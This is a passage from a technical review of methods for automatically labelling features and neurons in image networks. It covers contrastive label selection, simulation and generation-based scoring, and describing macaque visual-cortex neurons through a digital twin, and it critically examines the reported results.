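For the box feature, suppose that embeddings have only two dimensions, the first for "cat" and the second for "box". A cat in a box has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a cat alone has (1, 0). Without subtraction, "cat" scores higher than "box", by 0.8 to 0.6. The similarity of the two pictures is 0.8, so with $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6), and "box" scores higher. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the result is (0.4, 0.6), and "box" still scores higher.

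Subtraction can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrastive pictures showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting what the two sets of pictures had in common removed much of the animal content, and the method chose "elephant tree", the name of a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "african elephant".

### What contrast gained on photographs

The main test followed CoSy. An image generator made pictures from each label, and the label's score was the feature's average activation on those pictures, as a percentage of its highest activation on any real picture. The researchers tested 200 features from each of four sets: neurons from the classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and features from two SAEs trained on a CLIP model. The first column shows results for SemanticLens, and the other three show results for Contrastive Semantic Projection with $\gamma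 = 1$.

| Features | No contrast | Contrast in choosing | Plus labels written from one grid | Plus labels written from two grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| SAE, top-k | 50.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| SAE, standard | 29.0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

Contrast helped more in choosing a label than in writing one. It added 1.8 to 6.9 points when the method chose among existing class names. When the method wrote its own labels, the second grid added at most 2.1 points over using the first grid alone.

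For example, contrast corrected the label of one feature in the top-k SAE. Almost all of the feature's most activating pictures contain a spider, and methods without contrast labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spiders barely activated it. Given contrastive pictures of spiders and insects without webs, the method chose "spider web", and pictures generated from that label activated the feature strongly. The other methods had named the animal that usually sits in the web, and missed that the fifth most activating picture shows a web with no spider.

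However, like recall, this test does not penalise labels that are too narrow. SemanticLens labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "resort area", Linear Explanations labelled it "palm", and Contrastive Semantic Projection labelled it "thatch palm". "Resort area" is clearly worse because it describes the scenery around the trees. But if the neuron fires on all palms, "palm" is the best label, even though generated images of thatch palms would also activate the neuron. On the simulation score, which does penalise narrow labels, Linear Explanations had the highest average, 0.28, compared with 0.26 for Contrastive Semantic Projection.

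### Skin lesions

The researchers also tried the method on a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions, as a case study in melanoma detection. They trained an SAE on its responses to about 25,000 close-up photographs of benign and malignant lesions, and labelled 64 features. GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate labels because the InternVL models tended to produce generic, non-medical ones. The researchers had no image generator for such pictures, so they could test the labels only with a simulation score, using the dermatology model DermLIP as the simulator.

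The original list of candidates contained only eight diagnoses. Adding labels written from activating pictures raised the simulation score by 13% on average across the labelling methods, and adding labels written from contrasting pictures raised it by 35%. SemanticLens scored 0.16 with the labels from activating pictures and 0.20 with the contrastive labels, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.23 with both. Contrastive Semantic Projection with $\gamma = 0.5$ scored highest at 0.25, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is small given standard errors of about 0.02.

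With $\gamma = 1$ it reached only 0.22. The activating and contrastive pictures had an average similarity of 0.96, so full subtraction left little. For a pair with exactly that similarity, the remaining vector is 28% as long as the original.

For one feature, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", a term for a magnified view of hair and scalp. This label describes how the photographs were taken, and the contrastive pictures were taken the same way, so it could not explain why the feature fired on one set and not the other. Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which is more useful to know about a medical model if it is correct. Dermatologists have not judged the labels, and the researchers say that such judgments are needed.

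### Faces, tissue and satellite images

The most similar pictures do not always make the best contrast. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of selecting and presenting pictures on three collections: computer-generated faces, tissue samples from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. GPT-4.1 labelled SAE features and scored each label by detection on up to 200 new pictures. Half of these activated the feature, so guessing gives an F1 of about 50%.

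More example pictures helped on all three collections, but the best setting for other choices varied by collection. For faces, showing the pictures in two grids scored 59.9%, compared with 56.1% for showing them one by one. For tissue and satellite images, separate pictures did better. Examples in the top fifth of the activation range or higher also worked well for faces. For the other two collections, examples from a wider range were better, and using only the strongest lowered the score by about six points. Meissen and colleagues suspect that the strongest examples are often outliers. For instance, a feature for weakly stained tissue may activate most strongly on an empty slide.

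They also tested four kinds of contrast. For the counterfactual kind, an image generator produced two versions of the same picture, one with the feature's activation raised and one with it lowered. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Contrasting pictures | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random non-activating pictures | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Similar real pictures | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
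| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Counterfactuals were best for faces, where many features correspond to something removable, such as glasses or a hat. For tissue and satellite images, they were worse than using no contrasting images. Many concepts in those images fill the whole picture, and it is unclear, for example, what a picture of open water should look like without the water.

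The poor result for similar real pictures is harder to reconcile with Contrastive Semantic Projection, which relies on them. The two studies searched for similar pictures differently. Meissen and colleagues first shifted a picture's embedding to remove the feature, then looked for the nearest real picture, and they concluded that real pictures differing only in the feature are rare. Their test may also favour random contrast, because a label gains little from excluding close lookalikes if the non-activating test pictures are mostly unrelated to the feature. Contrastive Semantic Projection only compared using two grids with using one, and never tried random pictures in the second grid, so some of its gain in writing labels may come from having any contrast at all.

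Many face features stayed hard to label, even with the contrast that worked best for faces. For 281 of the 512, neither random pictures nor counterfactuals led to a label with an F1 above 75%.

### Could the labeller and the scorer share a blind spot?

A scorer that makes the same mistake as the labeller will give a wrong label a high score. Contrastive Semantic Projection uses CLIP to find contrasting pictures and choose labels, and its simulation score uses SigLIP, a model of the same type. Captions for photographs of webs may well mention spiders. If both models have learned to associate webs with spiders, CLIP could label a web feature "spider", and SigLIP would then correctly predict high activations on pictures of empty webs.

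CLIP associates pictures with things they don't show, so a word can evidently match a picture well even when the object is absent. Oikarinen and Weng ran CLIP-Dissect on a collection of pictures without any birds, and it still named the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the little blue heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs.

A scorer without this weakness can still be fooled by things that usually occur together. Meissen and colleagues derive a simple approximation for the F1 of a wrong label:

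$$F1_{\text{wrong}} \approx c\,\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the F1 of the right label, and $c$ is the share of pictures showing one concept that also show the other, assumed equal in both directions. If 90% of pictures with spiders contain webs, 90% of pictures with webs contain spiders, and "spider web" has an F1 of 0.95, then "spider" gets about 0.86. The label "spider" could get the same score for a feature that detects spiders moderately well.

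The best evidence on shared blind spots comes from human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues scored the labelling methods first with SigLIP and then with crowd-sourced human ratings, and the ranking stayed largely the same. Linear Explanations, which had learned its labels from SigLIP's ratings, came first both times. This is evidence against a large shared error on ordinary photographs. But on ResNet-50, CLIP-type methods lost some of their advantage. Under SigLIP, CLIP-Dissect had beaten Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model, by 0.19 to 0.15. When the researchers left SigLIP's estimates out of the combined ratings, the two were about level at 0.15 and 0.16. CLIP-Dissect kept its lead on the other network, a vision transformer. SigLIP had also helped to select the pictures, so raters were less likely to see those in which it had failed to recognise the concept.

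The same concern arises outside the CLIP family when one model both writes and judges the labels. In the study by Meissen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judged its own labels and those from the smaller open model Qwen3-VL. With random contrasting pictures of faces, Qwen's labels scored 66.9% and GPT-4.1's scored 65.9%, which gives no sign that GPT-4.1 favoured its own labels.

Generated pictures check a label more directly, because the feature itself responds to them and no model has to rate how well they fit. The "spider" label failed that check. In the skin-lesion study, the same CLIP-type model supplied the features, found the contrasting pictures and provided the embeddings for choosing labels. Another vision-language model then scored the resulting labels. The study used neither generated pictures nor human raters, so an error shared by both models could have gone unnoticed.

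## Image networks: predicting activations patch by patch

The simulation scores in the last section are based on one prediction per picture. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) introduced this approach in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* because they thought earlier labels covered too little of what a neuron does. They set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how the classifier's results changed on ImageNet pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activate a neuron most, which CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% of pictures accounted for 31%.

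### One prediction per picture

Their labels are lists of concepts with weights. One neuron near the end of ResNet-50, for example, fires strongly on skiing and snow and more weakly on dogs, which no single phrase describes well. The predicted activation for a picture $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $c_i$ is a concept, $w_i$ is its weight and $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows it, as estimated by SigLIP. Suppose the label is 2 × "skiing" + 0.8 × "dog". A picture with probabilities of 0.95 for skiing and 0.05 for a dog gets a prediction of 1.94. A dog on a lawn, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.98, gets 0.80. The label "skiing or dogs" would predict about the same value for both.

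A SigLIP model also helps write the label. It estimates how likely each picture is to show each of several thousand concepts, and a regression then picks the few concepts whose weighted sum best matches the neuron's activations. For ResNet-50, the regression picked an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron.

Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and the simulator should be different models, because otherwise labels based on a shared misunderstanding, or even written in an unintelligible code, could score highly. They used two different SigLIP models, which could still share mistakes, so they repeated the test with an older CLIP model as the simulator. The average score of their ResNet-50 labels fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the average for CLIP-Dissect's labels fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The similarity between the two SigLIP models had evidently raised the scores of Oikarinen and Weng's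 labels, but it did not explain their whole lead over CLIP-Dissect's.

These averages come from 10,000 pictures that the explainer had not seen, chosen without regard to activation. Such a large test is practical because SigLIP processes each picture once and can then compare the result with any number of labels. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. Their labels scored 0.07, on a scale where 1 means that the network's losses stay the same and 0 means that the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation.

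The simulator also cannot predict where in the picture a neuron is active. Oikarinen and Weng think this partly explains why scores were lower in earlier layers, averaging 0.23 in the first block of ResNet-50.

### Outlining the label in the picture

Predicting where a feature is active requires a model that can find things in a picture. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a segmentation program, which outlines the areas that match a phrase. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT, a model that reads images and text, and used a larger LLaVA model to write the labels. For each of 5,000 features, they took the five pictures that activated it most strongly and compared the areas outlined for its label with the areas where it was active.

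The average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen pictures. It was 0.39 for labels that named materials but only 0.10 for those that named colours. However, human experts who checked a sample of 60 labels against the active areas judged 75% to be correct, so a label can be right even when the outlines match poorly.

Xu and colleagues, whose simulator also worked with outlines, had first tried to simulate activations with GPT-4o. This required a prediction for each patch of the image, and GPT-4o could not keep track of the patches and their positions.

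GPT-4o wrote different labels when masks highlighted the areas where a neuron was active. For one neuron, it wrote "things related to indoor settings or rooms" from the plain images and "things related to lamps" from the masked ones.

The labels of 800 neurons that respond mainly to images had an average simulation score of 0.16. Neurons that respond mainly to text averaged 0.24, but their labels were not necessarily better. GPT-4o predicted text activations on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas image activations were predicted with outlines, which cannot show that a neuron responds more to a lamp's shade than to its base.

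Outlines also distinguish poorly between labelling methods. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared three methods on SAE features from the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. All three methods had an average IoU between 0.20 and 0.23. They also generated pictures from each label and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photograph did. This rate ranged from 66% to 84% across the methods.

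One of the three methods uses steering, which means changing activations by hand, instead of example pictures. The researchers give the model a blank white picture, add the feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and ask the language model to describe the picture. The resulting labels were worse on the generated pictures, but they helped reveal a common mistake in labels written from examples. For one feature, the label based on the pictures that activated it most strongly was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries.

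To see how common this was, Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods' IoU differed most. In InternVL3, 125 of these features had a background label from steering and an animal label from example pictures with the active areas highlighted. Hiding the inactive areas completely reduced the number to 19. These features are not typical, but the comparison suggests that explainers make fewer mistakes of this kind when they see only the parts of a picture that activate the feature.

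### Captioning each patch

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues used a language model as the simulator in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They turned each picture into a numbered list of captions, one for each part, and then followed the 2023 method for text almost unchanged.

1. An image encoder divides each picture into small patches and computes a list of activations for each one. The researchers train an SAE on these lists. Most SAEs for image networks use one list for the whole picture, which does not show where a feature fires.
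2. They divide the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA 1.5 describes the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells. The activation for a cell is the average over the patches inside it.
3. For each feature, they find the ten pictures with the highest average activation. Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google, receives the 80 captions from five of these pictures, each with an activation from 0 to 10, and writes a one-sentence label.
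4. The same Gemma model then receives the label and 160 new captions, from the other five strong pictures and five random ones. It predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for each caption.
5. The simulation score is the correlation between the 160 predictions and the real activations.

The researchers used three image datasets: a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 5,794 bird photographs from CUB-200, and 4,572 pictures of everyday objects and animals from Caltech 101. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). Pairing each dataset and encoder with three types of SAE gave 27 combinations, and the researchers labelled 200 of the 12,288 features in each. The average simulation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

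As a control, they shuffled the captions for one of the combinations, and the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do carry information about the activations. The size of the language model made little difference on the same combination. Gemma 4 models with 4, 12 and 26 billion parameters scored 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33, respectively.

Oikarinen and Weng advise against using one model as both explainer and simulator. Here Gemma does both, and it relies on LLaVA's captions each time. Suppose a feature responds to ripples of any kind, and LLaVA describes rippled sand as water. Gemma will label the feature "water" and then correctly predict high activations for the sand, because the caption says it is water.

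### A label that scored 0.76

A label can score well and still omit something that activates the feature. Gemma labeled one feature from the bird photographs as responding to "green vegetation", especially the textures and shapes of leaves, grass and plants, and the label scored 0.76. But the label doesn't mention sky, even though the examples Gemma received included a cell showing blue sky with clouds. That cell had an activation of 6, the same as a leaf and higher than a grassy field, which had 5.

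The test did little to reveal this. Chiaburu and colleagues print the results for 11 of the 160 cells, six from the first picture in the test and five from the last.

| Cells | Real activations | Gemma's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First picture | 5, 5, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 8, 4, 9, 9, 5 |
| Last picture | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation for these 11 cells is 0.94. If Gemma had predicted 5 for every cell in the first picture and 0 for every cell in the last, the correlation would have been 0.97. A simulator can therefore score well by predicting which pictures activate the feature, even if it can't predict where in the picture the feature fires. The shuffling control does not rule this out, because it presumably moved captions between pictures. Shuffling captions only within each picture would show how much of the score depends on location.

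Scores from this test are therefore not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who tested only on pictures that strongly activate the neuron. The five random pictures also seldom show that a label is too broad, which is the usual weakness of top-and-random sampling.

### What a small cell leaves out

The sky in that example may have had a high activation because of its surroundings. The encoders are transformers, which mix information from all parts of a picture, so the activations for a patch of sky can also reflect the trees below it, but the caption describes only what is inside the cell. If a feature responds to sky above a forest but not to sky above the sea, the two captions may be identical, and the simulator then couldn't predict both activations correctly, whatever label it is given.

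The contents of small cells can also be hard to recognise. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each cell is only 56 pixels wide, and LLaVA described one as showing "possibly a lake or a river". Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in Gemma's labels were rather generic, which makes precise predictions harder. But captioning each cell separately should make it harder to mistake a branch for the bird sitting on it. Ferrando and colleagues found that this error was common with whole pictures.

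In a 4 × 4 grid, each cell is 56 pixels wide and may contain an eye, a beak and some sky, so its average activation does not show which of them the feature responded to. An 8 × 8 grid would separate them better, but LLaVA would have to describe squares only 28 pixels wide. Chiaburu and colleagues chose 4 × 4 as a compromise after several attempts, and they say that the grid size strongly affects the quality of the labels. A low score may therefore mean that the grid does not suit the feature.

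The choice of features probably favours the method. The researchers considered only features that fired in more than 320 cells across the collection, then kept the 200 with the highest average activation. This selects for features that respond to common things that fill large areas, such as grass, water and branches. Features that respond to small or rare details are less likely to be included, and the cells are least suitable for these.

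### The user study

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave people the same task as Gemma. They chose two features from an SAE trained on the bird photographs, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. Participants saw five pictures that strongly activated the feature, with the activation printed on each of the 16 cells, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then saw ten more pictures, five strongly activating and five random, and predicted whether the activation of each cell was low, medium or high. This took 25 minutes on average. The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants who gave a usable description of at least one feature.

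| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma predicted the activations better than the average participant, even though it read captions while the participants saw the pictures. Most participants identified the branches and the water, but their predictions varied widely in accuracy. Some gave partly right descriptions, such as "background/tree", or suggested that the feature responded to the bird's habitat.

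The researchers then asked whether Gemma and the participants did well on the same pictures. Six of the 20 test pictures had no activation in any cell, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. On the other 14, the correlation between Gemma's scores and the participants' scores was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma correctly predicted zero everywhere for four of the six inactive pictures, and seven of the 16 participants did so for all or almost all of the six.

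The study by Chiaburu and colleagues supports the claim that pictures that are easy for Gemma also tend to be easy for people. This is narrower than their conclusion that the score reflects the quality of explanations as people perceive it. A score meant to measure interpretability should be higher for features that people find easier to understand. Testing that would require many features, including some with low scores, but this study used only two, both easy to name.

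### Measures that disagree

Researchers often judge SAEs for image networks by measures that are easy to calculate and need no labels. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these with the simulation score. Reconstruction ($R^2$) is 1 when the SAE reproduces the encoder's activations perfectly. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, so a value near 1 means that at least two features are near-duplicates. The monosemanticity score is meant to show whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another.

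The table gives the lowest and highest results for each type of SAE across the nine combinations of encoder and collection. The matching-pursuit SAE picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

| SAE type | Share of features active | Reconstruction | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
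| Top-k | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

All three types reconstruct the activations well, but their simulation scores differ widely. Matching pursuit has the highest simulation scores and the lowest monosemanticity scores. Across the 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues' averages imply that the simulation score has a correlation of 0.22 with reconstruction and −0.33 with monosemanticity.

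Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. SAEs with fewer active features had higher coherence. In the usual theory behind SAEs, the directions for different concepts are nearly at right angles, so an SAE with few active features should also have low coherence.

The two scores designed to measure interpretability also gave conflicting results on whether an SAE helps. For DINOv2's final layer on the bird photographs, SAE features had a higher simulation score than the encoder's own activations (0.35 versus 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 versus 0.060).

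Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the study calculated monosemanticity:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,a_j\,s_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's activation on picture $i$, rescaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$. The sum is divided by the total number of pairs, including those that do not activate the feature. A feature that fires at full strength on one picture in 100 and is zero on the rest therefore cannot score above about 0.0001, even if those it fires on are identical. The formula penalises features for firing rarely, and the matching-pursuit SAE's features fire the least.

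Two of the three SAE types also have unusually many active features. The standard SAE has about 6,000 active on each patch and the top-k SAE about 2,500, while the encoders' own activation vectors have only 384 or 768 entries. Only the matching-pursuit SAE, with at most 100, is close to sparse, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how the measures behave on properly sparse SAEs.

### Checking against human annotations

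*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, European Conference on Computer Vision 2026) used sparser SAEs and a different standard, existing human annotations of what each picture shows. Most of the SAEs had 32 active features per picture, from dictionaries of 128 to 4,096. The annotations came from two datasets: CUB-200, with 312 attributes such as the shape of a bird's bill, and COCO, with 80 kinds of object.

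For each concept, they looked for the SAE feature whose firing matched the annotations with the highest F1 score. They also tried groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any of its features fired. The groups scored higher, which suggests that SAEs often spread a concept over several features.

Some matches arise only because certain things usually appear together. To catch these, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example by giving a bird a spotted breast or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If a feature really detects umbrellas, it should switch off when the umbrella is removed. After manual checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes.

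They then calculated each measure for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. A useful measure should give the trained SAEs clearly better scores. The monosemanticity score barely changed, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between pictures was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. But the match with human annotations fell clearly, and the score on edited pictures dropped to nearly zero.

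These results support the doubts that Chiaburu and colleagues raise about common SAE measures, and they come from SAEs that do not share the problem of too many active features. They also show that human annotations can be a more reliable standard, at least for the concepts they cover.

Even so, the two measures that passed did not always agree. On the bird pictures, SAEs that matched the annotations better also tended to respond better to the edits. On COCO, the correlation was almost zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Larger dictionaries kept improving the match with annotations, but beyond a certain size, most SAEs responded less well to the edits. One feature matched to "sports ball" shows how this can happen. The four pictures that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, but one showed no ball.

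Klotz and colleagues did not test simulation scores, and Chiaburu and colleagues did not calculate theirs for an untrained SAE, so neither study shows whether the simulation score would pass the same check.

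## Neurons in the monkey visual cortex: testing descriptions by generating images

Researchers can also test a description of a neuron by generating pictures from it. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this for neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They ran the new pictures through a digital twin, a network trained to predict how the recorded neurons respond to any image, instead of showing them to the animals.

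### Scoring a label by its pictures

The original *CoSy* test compares pictures generated from a label with ordinary ones. One of its two scores is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary picture does, so a useless label scores about 0.5. *CoSy* checked this score on 50 output neurons from each of four image classifiers, where the correct label is the class name. Correct labels averaged 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels between 0.44 and 0.49. *LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, still uses this score.

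The test works less well for labels that are hard to turn into images. MILAN produced labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which scored close to chance, probably in part because the image generator had difficulty making useful images from them. Every labelling method also scored lower in the early layers of a classifier, where neurons tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to describe in words and hard to generate from a description.

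### V1, V4 and their digital twins

V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Its neurons respond to edges and stripes with a particular orientation and spacing (spatial frequency), and a standard formula called the Gabor function describes these responses well. V4 is a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures, colours and combinations of these, and no comparable formula exists for it. Lad and colleagues wanted to know whether language could describe V4 neurons instead.

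*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* by Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) describes the recordings. For each area, two monkeys kept their eyes on a small spot while natural images appeared for 120 milliseconds each, and a thin silicon probe recorded the firing of individual neurons. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, plus a small test set shown repeatedly.

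Each twin combines a network already trained to classify photographs with a small readout for each recorded neuron, which turns the network's activations into a predicted response. The activations come from the first layer of a ConvNeXt for V1 and a middle layer of a ResNet-50 for V4. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose predicted and average recorded responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4. This left 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, only 52% of the V4 neurons recorded. The excluded V4 neurons may be the hardest to describe.

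Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the screen is grey, and some images reduce their firing below that baseline. Others are nearly silent until a preferred image appears, so they have almost no activity to suppress. The researchers therefore looked for suppressing images only in neurons with graded responses, 343 in V1 and 166 in V4.

### One neuron through the loop

One of the V4 neurons responds to eyes. To find this out, the researchers equalised the contrast of 1.2 million ImageNet pictures within the part the neuron responds to, then ran the pictures through the twin. They kept the 15 with the highest predicted response and, for neurons with graded responses, also the 15 with the lowest.

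Lad and colleagues then had Gemini 3.0 Pro describe each picture in a long paragraph, with instructions to give shades, materials, proportions and positions precisely enough for someone to recreate the picture from the words alone. They used captions because current models compare many texts more reliably than many pictures. To check how much of the pictures the captions preserved, they had the image generator Imagen 4.0 redraw pictures from their captions. The redrawn pictures resembled the originals much more than they resembled random pictures, though fine details varied.

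Next, Gemini used the captions of the strongest pictures to write a one-paragraph label, which the researchers call a semantic hypothesis. They told it to describe visible shapes rather than objects, for example "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" instead of "an eye". They also asked for the feature's size, position, orientation and colours, and for what could change without affecting the response. Gemini wrote a separate label for the weakest pictures. The printed prompt contains only one set of captions, so Gemini apparently could not compare the two sets. It also had no chance to revise either label after seeing how the neuron responded.

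Gemini used the label to write 15 varied descriptions of new pictures, and Imagen generated one picture from each. For the eye neuron, the pictures showed round, glossy forms with bright highlights, surrounded by skin and similar textures. They did not fully reflect that the neuron responds to eyes on backgrounds of any colour.

The last step corrects the layout, which language models often get wrong. The researchers rotated each picture by any angle, shifted it by up to 1.5% of its width or height, and scaled it to between 0.9 and 1.1 times its size. The twin predicted the neuron's response to every version, and they kept the highest response, or the lowest when testing a suppressing label. They then compared it with the predicted responses to the 1.2 million original ImageNet pictures. A response above the 95th percentile is higher than the predicted responses to 95% of those pictures.

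### Results beside random pictures

Rotation and scaling could raise the response to any picture, so the researchers put randomly chosen ImageNet pictures through the same search. The table gives the share of neurons that reached each threshold.

| Area and direction | Threshold | Pictures from the label | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
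| V4, activation | above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppression | below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activation | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activation | above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppression | below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

According to the paper, the third column counts a neuron as a success if the best of its 15 generated pictures passes. Since 5% of ImageNet pictures lie above a neuron's 95th percentile, the best of 15 random pictures would pass for 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of neurons, even without rotation. The reported baseline is only 8.8%, far too low for a best of 15. The paper's graphs show a median percentile for each neuron, so the baseline may describe a typical random picture after adjustment. The comparison is fair if the third column also contains medians, but if it contains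 the best of 15, the baseline should be several times higher.

The results for activation hold up either way. Pictures made from the labels passed the 99th percentile for 84.4% of neurons in V4 and 80.6% in V1, while the best of 15 unadjusted random pictures would do so for only 14%. The result for suppression in V1 is less certain. The pictures made from the labels reached 56.6%, hardly better than the 54% expected from 15 random pictures, although they did clearly better at the 1st percentile, with 47.8% compared with 14%.

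The V1 suppression rate also changes little with the threshold, from 59.5% at the 10th percentile to 47.8% at the 1st. The suppressing labels therefore seem to work very well for about half of these neurons and hardly at all for most of the others.

### Known V1 tuning as a control

Nobody has independently established what V4 neurons respond to, so convincing but wrong V4 labels would be hard to recognise. Decades of experiments have established what V1 neurons respond to, so wrong V1 labels would have been a reason to distrust the method's V4 labels too. The V1 labels mostly fit the known results, describing oriented edges, spatial frequency and contrast polarity (whether a feature is lighter or darker than its surroundings). The prompt told Gemini that the neuron belonged to "a vision model" and never mentioned the brain.

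The control is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked about orientation and contrast polarity for every neuron, so the labels were likely to mention them anyway. The V1 pictures were greyscale and the V4 pictures were in colour, which by itself would explain why only the V4 labels mention colour. A stricter control would compare the orientation in each neuron's label with the orientation measured in that neuron's recordings.

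The generated pictures can't provide that check. The researchers included full rotations in the search because V1 neurons are sharply tuned to orientation and Imagen cannot reliably draw an edge at a given angle. The search could therefore find the right angle even if the label said only "a sharp dark edge", and the label would pass.

### How much gets lost in words

Each label could be accurate and the set could still miss how neurons relate to each other. Lad and colleagues tested this with representational similarity analysis, which here compares the similarities between neurons' activity with the similarities between their labels. For example, neurons A and B might both respond to round dark shapes, while C responds to stripes. Their activity might give similarities of 0.8 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C, while the wording of their labels might give 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4.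 Both measures rank the pairs in the same order, and the correlation between the two lists is 0.99. If the labels had made A and C the most similar pair, the correlation would have been much lower.

The real lists have 20,910 pairs for V4 and 95,703 for V1. To measure similarity in activity, the researchers represented each neuron by the twin's predictions of how the whole recorded population would respond to the pictures that drive that neuron most strongly. They then replaced the activity with numerical summaries of the pictures, captions, labels and generated pictures in turn. They used an image network, DINOv3, to summarise the pictures and a small Qwen language model to summarise the captions and labels. The table shows how well each type of summary preserved the similarities in activity.

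| Compared with activity for the original pictures | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Generated pictures | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Activity for the generated pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

All of these are far above chance. When the researchers shuffled the neurons, 95% of the correlations were below about 0.03.

The last row gives the correlation for the whole loop, from activity to words and back to activity. It is 0.49 in V4, close to what DINOv3 achieves directly from the original pictures, but only 0.25 in V1. Lad and colleagues attribute the difference to "sub-lexical" features, which are too fine to put into words, such as the exact orientation and spacing of stripes.

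The middle rows suggest that this is only part of the explanation. In V4, the loss occurs when pictures become captions, and condensing 15 captions into one label causes no further loss. In V1, the captions still have a correlation of 0.51 with activity, and most of the loss occurs when Gemini condenses them. Long descriptions in ordinary language evidently keep much of what distinguishes V1 neurons. The comparison is imperfect, since the caption figure averages eight texts about whole scenes and the label is a single text about one feature.

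The instructions for writing picture descriptions also required Gemini to give orientations and sizes in words, "not numbers or coordinates", so the descriptions could not include phrases like "tilted 37 degrees", which are ordinary English. Lad and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the limit comes from language itself, from how rarely people write such details down, or from what current models can draw.

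The fourth row shows a partial recovery, with similarities between generated pictures matching the activity better than similarities between labels do (0.43 versus 0.36 in V4, and 0.34 versus 0.23 in V1). The generator's only information about the neuron was text derived from the label, so the extra agreement must come from information that was already in the words but that the language model's summary of the text did not capture. The label row therefore probably overstates how much information the words themselves lose.

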